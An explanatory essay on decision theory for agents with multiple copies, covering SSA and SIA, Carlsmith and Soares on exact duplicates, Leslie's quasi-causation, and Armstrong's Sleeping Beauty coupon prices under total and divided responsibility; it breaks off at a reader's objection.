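# Deciding for copies of oneself: what one choice settles when the copies differ in measure

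## Copies, measure and the question of who decides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. Most of it assumes that one agent makes one choice. In some problems, however, the same agent exists more than once, in separate rooms, on separate days, in distant parts of a very large universe or in different branches of a quantum measurement, and every instance faces the same choice with the same information. Philosophers devised many of these cases to test theories of rational belief and action, but physicists need answers too. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) gives the example of the cosmological constant, which must fall in a narrow range for stars and life to exist. To judge whether its observed value is likely under a theory with many universes, physicists first need a rule for how the observers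 in those universes should reason.

In the simplest case, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it makes one copy of you, and on tails it makes two, in separate, identical rooms. Each copy knows these rules but not how the coin fell, so she does not know whether she is alone. Each can pay 60p for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. The set-up is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "incubator" (in some of his versions heads makes the pair), and the coupon comes from Armstrong (2017), *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. The 60p price is only illustrative.

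If you buy and the coin fell heads, you lose 60p. If it fell tails, you gain 40p. But on tails there is somebody in the other room who thinks exactly as you do and so will also buy if you do, which means you gain 80p between you.

Whether to buy the coupon depends on how likely you think tails is, what your buying brings about, and how much you care about money that goes to the other copy. Two people can agree on any two of these and still disagree about whether to buy. Armstrong (2016), in *Anthropics*, had already complained that writers on such problems put too much weight on beliefs about probability and neglected, among other things, whether the copies see their actions as linked.

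In this report, a *copy* is one of several instances of an agent that have the same evidence and reason in the same way. This is a strict definition, and there are looser ones. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish exact copies, who share all of the agent's observations, from decision-theoretic copies, who need only act as the agent does in every situation that matters to the problem.

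*Measure* is the weight a copy carries. In the coin case all copies weigh the same, so measure is just a headcount, but in other cases their weights can differ. Bostrom (2002), in *Observation Selection Theory*, imagines two observers in the dark with severe amnesia. One spends two hours in Room 1 and the other spends one hour in Room 2. He argues that each of them, at every moment, should give probability 2/3 to being in Room 1, because twice as many moments of experience happen there. He also suggests that a mind running on a faster computer might count for more per second, and asks whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more too. Depending on the theory, measure may come from number, quantum weight, physical size or simplicity of description.

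### What to believe about the coin

Suppose someone tells you that the coin fell tails. You now know everything about what this small world is like, but not which of the two rooms is yours. You lack a *self-locating belief*, a belief about your own position in the world rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the idea with David Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world. Neither knows whether he is the god on the tallest mountain, who throws down manna, or the one on the coldest mountain, who throws thunderbolts.

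The coin case mixes this sort of ignorance with the ordinary sort, and there are two well-known rules for handling the mixture.

The *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA, keeps each world's probability as it was and divides it among the observers in that world. Heads keeps its 1/2, which all goes to the single copy. Tails keeps its 1/2, which splits into 1/4 for each room. So the probability of tails is 1/2. (SSA also needs a decision about who counts as an observer of the relevant kind. Here that means every copy the machine makes.)

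The *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, weights each possible world by how many copies of you, or how much measure, it contains. Heads gets 1/2 × 1, tails gets 1/2 × 2, and one rescales so that the total is 1:

P(tails) = (1/2 × 2) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 2/3.

The same split appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which one person wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. People call the SSA answer halfing and the SIA answer thirding, after the probability each assigns to heads.

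Repeating the experiment does not settle who is right, because each side can point to a frequency that matches its number. If the machine is run a thousand times, about half the runs will come up tails, and about two-thirds of the copies will live in those runs.

Barlow gives a sharper example. The machine always fills Room 1 and fills Room 2 only on tails, and an outsider telephones Room 1. Somebody would answer however the fair coin landed, so the outsider learns nothing from the answer and still gives tails a probability of 1/2. The copy who answers learns that she is in Room 1, and she then has the same information as the outsider. Under SIA, she gave heads-and-Room-1 and tails-and-Room-1 a probability of 1/3 each before the call, so her probability of tails drops from 2/3 to 1/2 and she agrees with the outsider. Under SSA, updated in the usual way, she gave them 1/2 and 1/4, so her probability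 of tails drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and she disagrees with the outsider even though they have the same information.

That looks bad for SSA. But SIA conflicts with the equally natural idea that a copy who has learned only that she exists should keep the coin's original odds. Barlow proves that when the number of copies depends on chance, no probability assignment can satisfy both demands together with equal division between the rooms and a mild technical condition. If we give up the original odds, SIA is the only assignment left in cases like this one. Awkwardly, though, extending the same reasoning to cosmology in a plausible-looking way leads to certainty that the universe is infinite before anyone has made an astronomical observation. Barlow cites a review by Winkler suggesting that most philosophers are thirders, and allows that the telephone principle may suit some real experiments better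 than others. A copy holding 60p therefore has to decide while the question is still open.

### What buying the coupon brings about

In *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it causes and holds fixed everything the act cannot affect, including the other copies' choices. Your purchase sends no signal to the other room, so on tails it adds only your own 40p. Whether the other copy's 40p arrives does not depend on what you do.

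In *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what she should expect given that she does it. The other copy reasons as you do, so your buying is very strong evidence that she is buying too. If you buy, you should therefore expect the two of you to get 80p between you on tails. If you refuse, you should expect neither of you to get anything.

Evidential and causal decision theory both weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Evidential decision theory uses probabilities conditional on the act, while causal decision theory uses probabilities that reflect the act's causal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a difference between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which help to produce one. Causal decision theorists think that a sensible person wants efficacious acts and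 sees no value in an act that is only auspicious. Their opponents reply that people who act on the signs tend to end up richer.

Another approach is to follow an *ex ante policy*, the rule of action that has the highest expected value before any copy learns anything. Before the toss, you write a single instruction, "buy" or "refuse", for whoever comes to exist. Buying loses 60p on heads and gains the copies 80p jointly on tails, at even odds. You don't have to work out whether one copy's choice affects another's, because you are choosing for all of them at once. In the incubator story, nobody exists before the toss to write the instruction. Armstrong answers this with the principle that how a problem came about should make no difference to the choice, so the copies may reason as if an original had existed.

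The ex ante policy is a standard for comparing rules, and *updateless decision theory* is the view that an agent should follow that policy even after learning something. Wei Dai published the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), though the name came later. He pictures the agent as an algorithm and the world as a program that runs the algorithm in various places. Given an input, the agent finds every place where the same algorithm runs on that input, works out how the whole program would run for each possible output, and picks the output whose results it prefers. In the coin case, the algorithm runs in one place on heads and two on tails. Each world keeps its original weight of 1/2, so the copy never needs to work out how likely tails is given that she exists.

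For this coupon, an evidential decision theorist with halfer beliefs makes the same choice as an updateless agent, but the two differ in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, paying is the better policy, worth about $4,950 on average if the predictor never errs. After heads, paying only loses you $100. According to the LessWrong entry on *updateless decision theory*, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse at that point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. An updateless agent pays. It is debatable whether this is admirable consistency or a waste of $100, and people who consider it a waste will not be persuaded by an appeal to the ex ante policy in cases about copies either.

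### Whose money counts

Identical copies can want different things to happen. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who live in different countries and would fight each other, even though both believe "my country right or wrong". Similarly, two selfish copies would each want the money to come to *her* room.

An agent might instead care about the total winnings of all the copies, their average, or only some cause to which every copy's winnings go. These concerns can change the instruction written before the toss, where the coin has even odds and the choices in the two rooms must match. An agent who adds up the winnings weighs a loss of 60p against a gain of 80p and writes "buy". With the same assumptions about probability and causation, an agent who averages them weighs a loss of 60p against a gain of 40p per copy and writes "refuse".

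What a copy cares about also determines whether the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory matters. A copy who cares only about her own money places no value on the other copy's purchase, so it makes no difference whether her own purchase is evidence of it. The two theories can recommend different choices only if she gives some weight to what happens to the other copy, or if the other copy's choice affects her own payoff.

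This makes it hard to read a person's beliefs off her behaviour. Armstrong points out that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. The second copy on tails enters the evidential calculation through the effect, as a doubled gain, and enters the causal one through belief, as a doubled weight on tails. (Someone who lets it in by both doors has counted it twice.)

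Belief can serve as a link even in a problem that seems to contain only one agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An open box holds $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because her choice can't change what is in the closed one. But suppose, as Cooper and colleagues do, that the predictor works by simulating her, and that she thinks there is a 50% chance she is the simulation. Taking only the closed box then causes the million to be there if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is not. The expected advantage of taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so she takes one box without changing her mind about causation. Concern matters here too, because the calculation is right only if the simulation cares about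 money that the real agent will collect.

### Deciding "effectively"

Now suppose that the coin fell tails and both copies bought. They are 80p better off. What did each of them decide?

She may have decided the whole outcome, because the other copy was never going to refuse if she bought. She may have decided only a share of it, because two people made the 80p and their claims would total £1.60 if each claimed all of it. Or she may have decided only her own part, the 40p from her own coupon. The share and the part are both 40p here, so this example doesn't show how they differ. In a different offer, the copies receive £1 for a common fund if both press a button and nothing otherwise. An equal share is then 50p, but her own part has no fixed size, because her press adds the full £1 if the other copy presses and nothing if the other does not.

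People often say in such cases that each copy "effectively" decides for both, but this everyday phrase has no agreed definition. The nearest technical uses are narrower. Cooper and colleagues call a part of the environment "effectively a copy" of the agent when its probability of acting in any given way equals hers, which defines a kind of copy but leaves open how much her choice settles. Armstrong defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. The coin case has one, since the copies cannot buy in one room and refuse in the other, but knowing which combinations are possible does not determine how to credit the result. He also notes that how much "responsibility" a copy bears for a joint decision affects what she should do. Crediting each copy with the whole effect is *total responsibility*, and crediting each with a share is *divided responsibility*.

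The vagueness is perhaps tolerable in the plain coin case, but small changes to the case make it harder to accept. If the machine produces an extra copy who gets no offer, it is unclear whether she shares the credit and, if she does, how it should be divided. If the two copies have different evidence, they may still be applying the same rule, but to different facts. If the second room holds a close relative who agrees with you nine times in ten, instead of a copy, the link between the choices becomes a matter of degree. If one copy has ten times the measure of the other, we have to say whether her choice settles ten times as much, or whether both choices settle the same thing and only the payoffs have different weights. The copies can also differ in influence, since the coupon in one room may be worthless, and the copy who buys it cannot tell that she is in that room.

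## Two exact duplicates far apart: does one choice settle both?

In the coupon case, a copy has to think about the coin as well as the other room, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case without a coin. In it, you are a deterministic computer program, so the same starting state and inputs always lead you to do the same thing. On Monday somebody makes a perfect duplicate of you and puts him light years away. On Friday you each face a whiteboard and some markers in a simulated room, and you see exactly the same things.

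If you write "hello" on your whiteboard, "hello" appears on your duplicate's. You can draw something silly or change your mind at the last second, and the boards will still match. Carlsmith imagines a prize of ten million dollars for making them differ. You can't win it, because your duplicate thinks of every trick you think of. No signal between the rooms could produce the match, since light from yours would take years to reach his.

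Now add some money. Each of you can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for himself, and each cares only about his own money. These are your winnings:

| | Your duplicate sends | Your duplicate keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the other does, each of you gains by keeping, yet you would both be richer if you both sent. But exact duplicates choose alike, so either you both send and have a million each, or you both keep and have a thousand each. Carlsmith thinks you should obviously send, and he is willing to say that you control what your duplicate does.

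### What "I decide what he writes" could mean

If you say that you decide what your duplicate writes, you might mean that your writing causes his. You might mean that it is evidence of his, so that once you know what you wrote, you know what he wrote. Or you might mean that "I" refers to both bodies, in which case you decide what he writes because he is you.

Your writing doesn't cause your duplicate's writing, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. If somebody broke into your room and knocked the marker out of your hand, your duplicate would carry on writing.

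The evidential claim is true, but it may seem too weak. We would not normally say that reading a thermometer decides the temperature. With the whiteboards, though, you can write any message you like, for any reason or none, and the same message will be on the other board. Carlsmith finds the feeling of control strongest in cases like this, where the messages match whatever you do. The feeling is weaker when the match depends on both of you having the same serious reason to act.

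Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, had already looked for something between causing and merely giving evidence. He imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like a huge mirror, but when he pushes at it he touches flesh. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and he has met his double. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, so does his double. Leslie accepts that he throws only one stone. If he sees a snake creeping up on his double, he runs because he fears the matching snake on his own side, and his double runs from a fear of his own. Still, he thinks he *ensures* the second bird's death, because if he threw, his double would throw too. He calls this relation "quasi-causation".

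Ensuring runs both ways, unlike ordinary causation, since the double ensures Leslie's throw just as much as Leslie ensures his. It is also narrower than evidence, because it covers behaviour that comes from similar natures but not the natures themselves. Suppose some gene makes people likely to smoke and also gives them a disease. If you smoke, that may be evidence that your identical twin has the gene. Leslie says your smoking can help to ensure that your twin smokes, but it can't ensure that your twin has the gene.

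An evidential decision theorist doesn't have to draw this line, because she needs only the probabilities. She and Leslie agree that you should send the million in the whiteboard case. But they disagree about why the match matters, so they could choose differently when an act is evidence about somebody's genes.

### Which of the two is you?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on decision theory, thinks the case seems strange only because we start with the wrong idea of "you". In notes he sent to Carlsmith, he argues that when two bodies run the same mind with the same experiences, "you" refers to both. On his view, your duplicate's arm moves with yours because your action happens in two places.

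Soares starts his argument with a quantum coin that you toss and cover with your hand. He assumes that when you look, you will split into a person who saw heads and a person who saw tails. He thinks that before you look, there is no answer to which of them you are. There is only one of you so far, both later people will come from that one, and no physical fact makes you one of them rather than the other.

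Soares guesses that two identical bodies in identical rooms work in the same way, and he calls this one of his most confident guesses about this sort of question. A complete physical description of the universe, with both rooms in it, would not include an extra fact about which body was you. He concludes that both are you until they see something different, after which each can say "me" and mean only himself.

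The comparison is inexact because there is only one body before you look at the coin, so "you" can refer to only one thing, whereas the duplicates are already two bodies, light years apart. A critic can agree that no further physical fact picks out one duplicate as you and still say that each thinks his own thoughts and refers to himself when he says "I". To conclude that both are you, Soares also needs his view that a person is a pattern and not a particular body, which the coin example does not prove.

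People who work on self-locating belief usually take Lewis's two gods to show that you can know a complete description of the world and still have something to find out. On Soares's view, by contrast, exact duplicates have nothing of this kind to find out until their experiences differ. The coupon case tests this view, because it seems sensible for the copies to ask how likely they are to be in Room 1, where the telephone may ring. Soares could say that the question is about how one person will divide when the telephone rings, but he would then need to explain where the probabilities come from.

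None of this changes what you should do about the money if you accept that the choices must match. In each of the two possible outcomes, both bodies receive the same amount, so it doesn't matter whether "my money" means one body's winnings or both.

### The person and the decision procedure

The argument about "I" seems harder to defend when the duplicates aren't exact. Carlsmith gives one a blue hat and the other a red one. Each can now see which he is, so they no longer have the same experiences and "you" can't refer to both in Soares's sense. The boards may not match any more either, since one of you might start drawing blue hats. But the hats are unlikely to affect whether you send the money. Carlsmith thinks you should still send it if the link between the choices is strong enough, even if the people who copied you also changed your duplicate's values, so that you want to build a utopia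 and he wants to make paperclips.

Soares deals with this by separating a person from her *decision procedure*, the part of her thinking that takes in a problem and produces a choice. A simple choice about money may involve very little of her memories, her sense of humour or whatever she was thinking about a minute ago. The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes the same point with hair colour, height and taste in food. If your replica differed from you in these ways, you would have no new reason to keep the thousand, because what matters is that you both make this kind of decision in the same way.

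The post also claims that two rational players must make decisions in the same way. This is harder to accept, because causal and evidential decision theorists both think they are rational, yet they choose differently in this game. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, also notes that people can be alike because they are irrational in the same way. Two players' choices are therefore linked because the players reason alike, whether or not they reason well.

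Soares's example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone or try for a stag, which is worth more but takes both of them. He imagines that he and Carlsmith are sitting across a room from each other, facing a problem that turns out, after some arithmetic, to be a stag hunt. Both notice this, work out what each choice is worth and what the other is likely to do, and reach the same answer. Soares says that the calculation controls both their actions and that neither man controls the other.

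He offers a way to tell the difference. The two of them are asked to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures match. They might both try to guess the most obvious drawing, but they would probably fail to match, because the choice now depends on everything that makes Carlsmith different from Soares. With an exact duplicate, Carlsmith would get the bonus every time. If two people still match when a choice depends on personal detail, the whole person is present in both places, but if they match only on the simple problem, they share a procedure and not much else.

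In the terms that Cooper and colleagues use, Soares in the stag hunt is a decision-theoretic copy of Carlsmith without being an exact copy. (How much a choice settles when somebody reasons as you do only most of the time is a further problem.)

The distinction also changes what Soares says about Newcomb's problem. He imagines a predictor who cannot foresee what you would draw but can easily foresee whether you would take one box. The million is in the box because the predictor worked out that the procedure you follow takes one box. Soares doesn't think that you, the whole person, put it there. Suppose you bet on whether 7 divides 1331 after checking with a calculator. Later Soares checks whether 1331 is prime, and dividing by 7 is one of his steps. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet. In his view, a person is also a longer calculation, with the decision procedure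 as one part of it.

Carlsmith is only partly persuaded. He identifies with his whole self, so if a squid-like creature ten light years away ran his decision procedure, he would still feel that *he* was controlling *something else*. He finds the stag hunt helpful, but he can still think "if I go for the hare, the other hunter probably will too" and feel some control over the other hunter. He also asks whether he doesn't control what his own procedure produces. Soares replies that the procedure instead controls what *Carlsmith* does. But Soares allows that someone still torn over Newcomb's problem brings much more of her personality to the choice, and he wouldn't object to saying that she controls the procedure.

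By this point the two men agree about what will happen in every case they have discussed. Carlsmith says they will soon be arguing about the best way to talk, that Soares's way is coherent, and that he has no strong preference. Soares half agrees. He says that if necessary he would fall back on defending his use of "you" as the best way to make sense of the English word when a person exists more than once. The choice of words still affects how easily you might overestimate what you control. If you say you control everybody who shares your procedure, you may start to think they would copy your drawing too.

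### Why a causal theorist still keeps the thousand

The disagreement with causal decision theory is substantive, because it leads to a different choice. Lewis discussed this game with the same sums of money and held that you should take the thousand, however alike the players are and however certain they are that they will decide alike. He reasoned that the other player's choice does not depend causally on yours, so you will get your million or not whatever you do, and taking the thousand leaves you $1,000 better off than leaving it would.

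Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that your duplicate will send the money. A causal decision theorist holds that chance fixed and works out:

keep: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

send: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

Keeping gets you $1,000 more than sending, whatever the chance that your duplicate sends. Carlsmith objects that if you send, you should expect $1,000,000 rather than $10,000, because your duplicate will certainly have sent too.

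Being unsure which duplicate you are doesn't strengthen the case for giving up the thousand. The simulation argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem works only if the copy cares about the other's money, and here each duplicate cares only about himself. Holding the other's choice fixed, keeping the thousand makes you $1,000 richer whichever duplicate you are.

Leslie thinks the argument for keeping the thousand wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected. He replaces the replica with an actor who watches you and almost always copies what you do, so your choice causes the other one. A table of the four outcomes would still show that keeping pays more in each column, but it would be foolish to rely on this. Leslie is right that the table alone can't justify keeping the money, because you also need to know that the columns don't depend on your choice. Lewis can answer that they depend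 on it causally in the actor's case but not in the duplicate's. Leslie thinks an outcome you can ensure is as good as one you can cause, but Lewis denies this.

A causal theorist can also question whether control can run both ways, since you control your hand without it controlling you. Your duplicate's own state fully explains what he writes, and he has as much claim to control you as you have to control him. Perhaps the two of you only match, like two clocks set to the same time.

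Carlsmith answers that your own state on Monday also fixed what you would write on Friday. If that doesn't stop you from deciding what goes on your own board, it can't be what stops you from deciding what goes on your duplicate's. He relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though the past and the laws of nature determine it. You could keep a spare copy of your Monday state in a locked room and run it the following week with Friday's inputs. It would write whatever you had chosen to write, though nobody had touched it since Monday.

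This deals with the worry about determinism, but the two boards still differ, because your deliberation moves your own hand through an ordinary chain of causes and no such chain leads to your duplicate's. Whether that matters depends on what you should hold fixed when you imagine choosing differently. Lewis holds the duplicate's choice fixed. Soares objects that this means imagining something that can't happen, namely that you keep the money while your duplicate sends it. But in a deterministic world you can't do anything except what you in fact do, so everybody who deliberates has to imagine at least one impossible thing. Soares says that the dispute is about how to work out what would happen if you chose differently. Two duplicates who follow Lewis's advice end up with $1,000 each when they could have had a million, which makes his method look costly but doesn't show that it is incoherent.

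### Who counts, and for how much

If Carlsmith and Soares are right, the case helps show whose choices you should treat as changing with yours. For the drawing, these are only the choices of your exact duplicates. For the money, they include the choices of anyone who handles that problem the same way, whether their hat is blue or red. The link doesn't depend on what the duplicates believe about it, unlike the self-confirming links Armstrong describes, which hold because the agents believe in them.

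We can't learn from this case how much each of these choices should count. Your duplicate could run on a computer ten times the size of yours, or there could be a thousand of him, and the boards would still match. Soares separates the two questions in his coin example. He says that even if the coin is almost certain to land heads, there is no fact about which future person you already are. He treats how far you become one or the other as a different sort of question and does not pursue it.

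Leslie does take a view about credit. He imagines an election in which every Democrat is exactly like him in whatever affects voting, so they all vote if he votes and all stay in bed if he does. He concludes that he is responsible for the whole Democratic vote. So is every other Democrat, and he denies that sharing the responsibility reduces anyone's part of it. He recognizes that if each voter produced a fresh set of votes, the party would end up with infinitely many, and he answers that they are all ensuring the same votes. But someone could accept everything he says about who would turn out and still credit each Democrat with a single vote, and the match between their choices would not be evidence against that view.

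## A bet in the Sleeping Beauty problem: the whole effect or a share of it

If one vote is worth the trouble, a Democrat in Leslie's election should get out of bed whether he credits himself with the whole Democratic vote or only with his own. With some bets, though, how much you should pay depends on whether you credit yourself with the whole effect or only a share of it. Armstrong offers his coupon to Sleeping Beauty, and her case is simple enough to work out in full.

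Researchers explain the experiment to Beauty on Sunday and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday whichever way the coin lands, and that evening give her a drug that erases her memory of the day. They wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. Each time she wakes, she may pay £x for the coupon, which is worth £1 on tails.

Assume that Beauty cares about her total winnings from the experiment and values each extra penny equally. The two wakings on tails are copies on different days instead of in different rooms, so she buys on both days or on neither. If her rule is to buy, she loses x on heads and makes 2(1 − x) on tails. But she buys only one coupon at each waking, and she has to decide how much of the 2(1 − x) to attribute to that purchase.

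### Four prices for one coupon

The terms total and divided responsibility come from Armstrong's *Anthropics*, which the Future of Humanity Institute first issued as a technical report in 2012. If the coin lands tails, Beauty credits her purchase with the full 2(1 − x) under total responsibility and with half of that, 1 − x, under divided responsibility. If it lands heads, she wakes only once, so she counts a loss of x under both.

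Neither way of counting is obviously unreasonable. Suppose ten people must all vote yes for a policy to pass. Each could think her vote makes the whole difference between having the policy and not having it, or a tenth of that difference. Suppose instead that each yes vote brings in a tenth of the policy. If all ten are sure to vote alike, this seems to change nothing, and Armstrong thinks that makes the idea of a share quite natural.

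Beauty also needs a probability for tails, which is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. That gives four possible calculations:

| Probability rule | Responsibility | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | divided | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x | 2/3, or about 67p |
| SSA | total | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3, or about 67p |
| SIA | total | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3 | 4/5, or 80p |
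| SSA | divided | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x | 1/2, or 50p |

To check these prices, suppose the researchers run the experiment a thousand times and get 500 heads and 500 tails. At 60p a coupon, a Beauty who always buys loses £300 on the heads runs and makes £400 on the tails runs, for a gain of £100. A Beauty who combines SSA with divided responsibility would have refused to buy. At 75p, always buying loses £375 on heads and makes £250 on tails, for a loss of £125. A Beauty who combines SIA with total responsibility would still have bought. Since Beauty wants the largest total, both are making a mistake by their own standards.

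More wakings make the mistakes worse. If tails meant ten wakings instead of two, the break-even price would be 10/11 of a pound, about 91p. SSA with divided responsibility would still give a maximum price of 50p, while SIA with total responsibility would give 100/101, about 99p.

### Why two of the prices agree

The two 67p prices agree for the same reason that an evidential halfer and a causal thirder usually make the same choices. In each case the second waking doubles the weight of the tails winnings only once, either through Beauty's belief in tails (under SIA) or through the credit she gives her choice (under SSA). She would pay up to 80p if she counted the second waking in both her belief and the credit, and only 50p if she counted it in neither.

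The agreement doesn't depend on the details of the coupon. As Barlow shows, the rescaling in SIA always amounts to dividing by the expected number of copies. Let N be the number of copies, G the total gain to all of them and E the average over the ordinary odds of the coin. A copy's equal share is G/N, so the two calculations are:

SIA with divided responsibility: E[N × G/N] / E[N] = E[G] / E[N]

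SSA with total responsibility: E[G]

For the coupon, E[G] is 1 − 3x/2 and E[N] is 3/2, and dividing one by the other gives the 2/3 − x in the table. As long as Beauty's choice doesn't affect how many copies there are, E[N] is the same positive number for every option. Dividing by it can't change which option is best. (This assumes that she shares the credit among exactly the copies she counted when working out the probabilities, which is open to dispute in other cases.)

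The two mistaken pairings give E[N × G] / E[N] and E[G/N], and neither matches Beauty's preferences as we have described them. The first would be right if she valued each pound twice as much on tails because she was awake twice, and the second if she cared about her average winnings per waking.

### Linked decisions

Beauty can reach the 67p price without deciding what to believe when she wakes up. Armstrong's method, *anthropic decision theory*, uses only the coin's ordinary odds, what Beauty wants and the fact that she makes the same choice each time she wakes.

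On Sunday, Beauty can calculate that a rule of buying at price x would give her an expected gain of 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she would want her later selves to buy below 2/3 and refuse above it. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a later decision if her later self will remember the commitment and want the same things. She might leave money with someone who will release it only on certain conditions, or just try to be a consistent person.

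Armstrong argues that the Sunday commitment matters even if Beauty doesn't remember Sunday. In the example, a second drug makes her forget her life before Monday but leaves her wishes and her knowledge of the experiment intact. Someone then offers, for a fee, to restore her memories while she decides about the coupon. She has no reason to pay, since nothing she would remember is relevant to the decision.

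The arithmetic is the same as for SSA with total responsibility. However, the 1/2 here is the probability an outsider would give each side of the coin, and Beauty can use it whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

So far the wakings have been identical. For agents who differ, Armstrong relies on *self-confirming linkings*. A linking between two agents' choices is self-confirming if believing in it leads both agents to make it true. For example, if two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, both defect and so choose alike, which means that this linking is not self-confirming.

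An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then picks the option with the highest expected value, given the linking and the outsider's probabilities. Causal decision theorists could be said to have their own linking, which is that each will act as if the choices were independent. This linking is also self-confirming, but it leaves them worse off in a prisoner's dilemma.

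Agents can also behave alike without being linked. Suppose the agent at each waking has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more than its face value. Below 67p, both agents buy whether or not they like the colour, and above 72p, both refuse. Between these prices, if they assumed that their choices were linked, only an agent who liked the colour would buy, so the assumption could be false. If they don't assume a link, neither buys at these prices, so they are certain to behave alike even though their choices aren't linked.

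This usefully restricts the idea of an effective decision. An agent can count another agent's matching choice as part of what she decides only if she can rely on the match while she deliberates without causing their choices to differ.

Armstrong doesn't claim that anthropic decision theory is the ideal theory of choice. When agents differ, they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and the theory needs a method they agree on. Identical copies don't have this problem, because one can't expect to gain at another's expense while both follow the same rule.

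### How the price depends on what Beauty wants

Beauty would pay the same 67p if all her winnings went to a cause she cared about, since a pound for the cause counts the same whichever waking she won it in.

If she cares about the average winnings of her wakings, she counts a gain of 1 − x on tails and a loss of x on heads, so her top price is 50p. SSA and divided responsibility gave the same price, but here it isn't a mistake. She divides the value of the winnings because of what she cares about, not because of a view about how much her purchase achieves.

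The average also depends on whom she includes in it. Suppose she cares about other people too, whom the bet doesn't affect. Including one such person raises her top price from 50p to about 57p. Including ten raises it to about 65p, and with a very large number the price approaches 67p. Armstrong compares this to a well-known difficulty with SSA, which is that a halfer's probabilities can change when she counts more people as observers of the relevant kind.

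A selfish Beauty is harder to deal with, and Armstrong has changed his mind about her. He once grouped selfish copies with the halfers, but warned that their case was complicated. He later argued that they should bet like thirders. By 2017 he thought both answers could be right, because there are two ways of being selfish when copies exist.

The machine that makes people shows why. On tails, it makes two otherwise identical people, whom Armstrong calls Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, it makes only one of them, chosen with equal probability. So there is a 1/4 chance that only Beauty exists, a 1/4 chance that only Snow White exists and a 1/2 chance that both do.

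If Beauty is *physically selfish*, she cares only about the person in her own body. A world where Snow White exists instead of her is worth nothing to her either way, so buying is worth:

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4

She pays up to 67p. If she is *psychologically selfish*, she treats whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has exactly her mind. On tails she still cares about only one of the two. Buying is now worth:

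1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

She pays up to 50p. Both Beauties use the same probabilities and ignore the other copy's winnings on tails. They disagree only about how much a loss matters when it falls on someone exactly like them in a world where they don't exist. Nobody has to answer that question in ordinary life, so our usual idea of selfishness doesn't cover it.

Armstrong thinks it pointless to argue about which kind is the real one. One reader objected that people who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds might still argue about whether the first penguin they see is one, and that there could still be a best answer. The objection is fair, but someone who accepts it still has to say what the best answer is.

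At least one kind of selfishness seems unstable. Suppose a woman doesn't know whether she is Beauty or Snow White. She averages over the people she might be on tails, and ignores any world in which she doesn't exist. She will pay up to 50p. If she then learns her name, whichever it is, she rules out half of the heads cases but none of the tails cases, so she will pay up to 67p. She therefore refuses a 60p coupon while knowing that she would want it as soon as she heard her name. Armstrong answers that her wishes are inconsistent, because she values the heads world in full while she is unsure who lives in it, but drops half of it afterwards. His two kinds of selfish agent avoid this because each values the heads world in the same way before and after she learns her name.

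The prices for selfish Beauties depend on an extra assumption, because one selfish copy has no reason to keep a promise that benefits the other. Armstrong assumes that people should choose alike in two situations if the possible linked choices and the payoffs are the same in both. The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same payoffs as the averager, and the physically selfish one expects exactly half of what a Beauty who adds up everyone's winnings expects. A causal decision theorist could reject the assumption because it treats the linked choices as the only ones that matter. Armstrong replies that even a causal decision theorist would want everyone else to follow it.

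### Is responsibility a free constant?

When Armstrong discussed responsibility with his readers, one objected that it had no place in decision theory, because Beauty is trying to get what she wants and shouldn't care how much credit or blame she deserves. If we may multiply the gain on tails by any number, we can get whatever price we like. For example, a halfer who multiplied it by nine would pay up to 90p. The reader added that dividing by the number of copies merely undoes the difference between SIA and SSA, so the agreement between the two pairings is no surprise.

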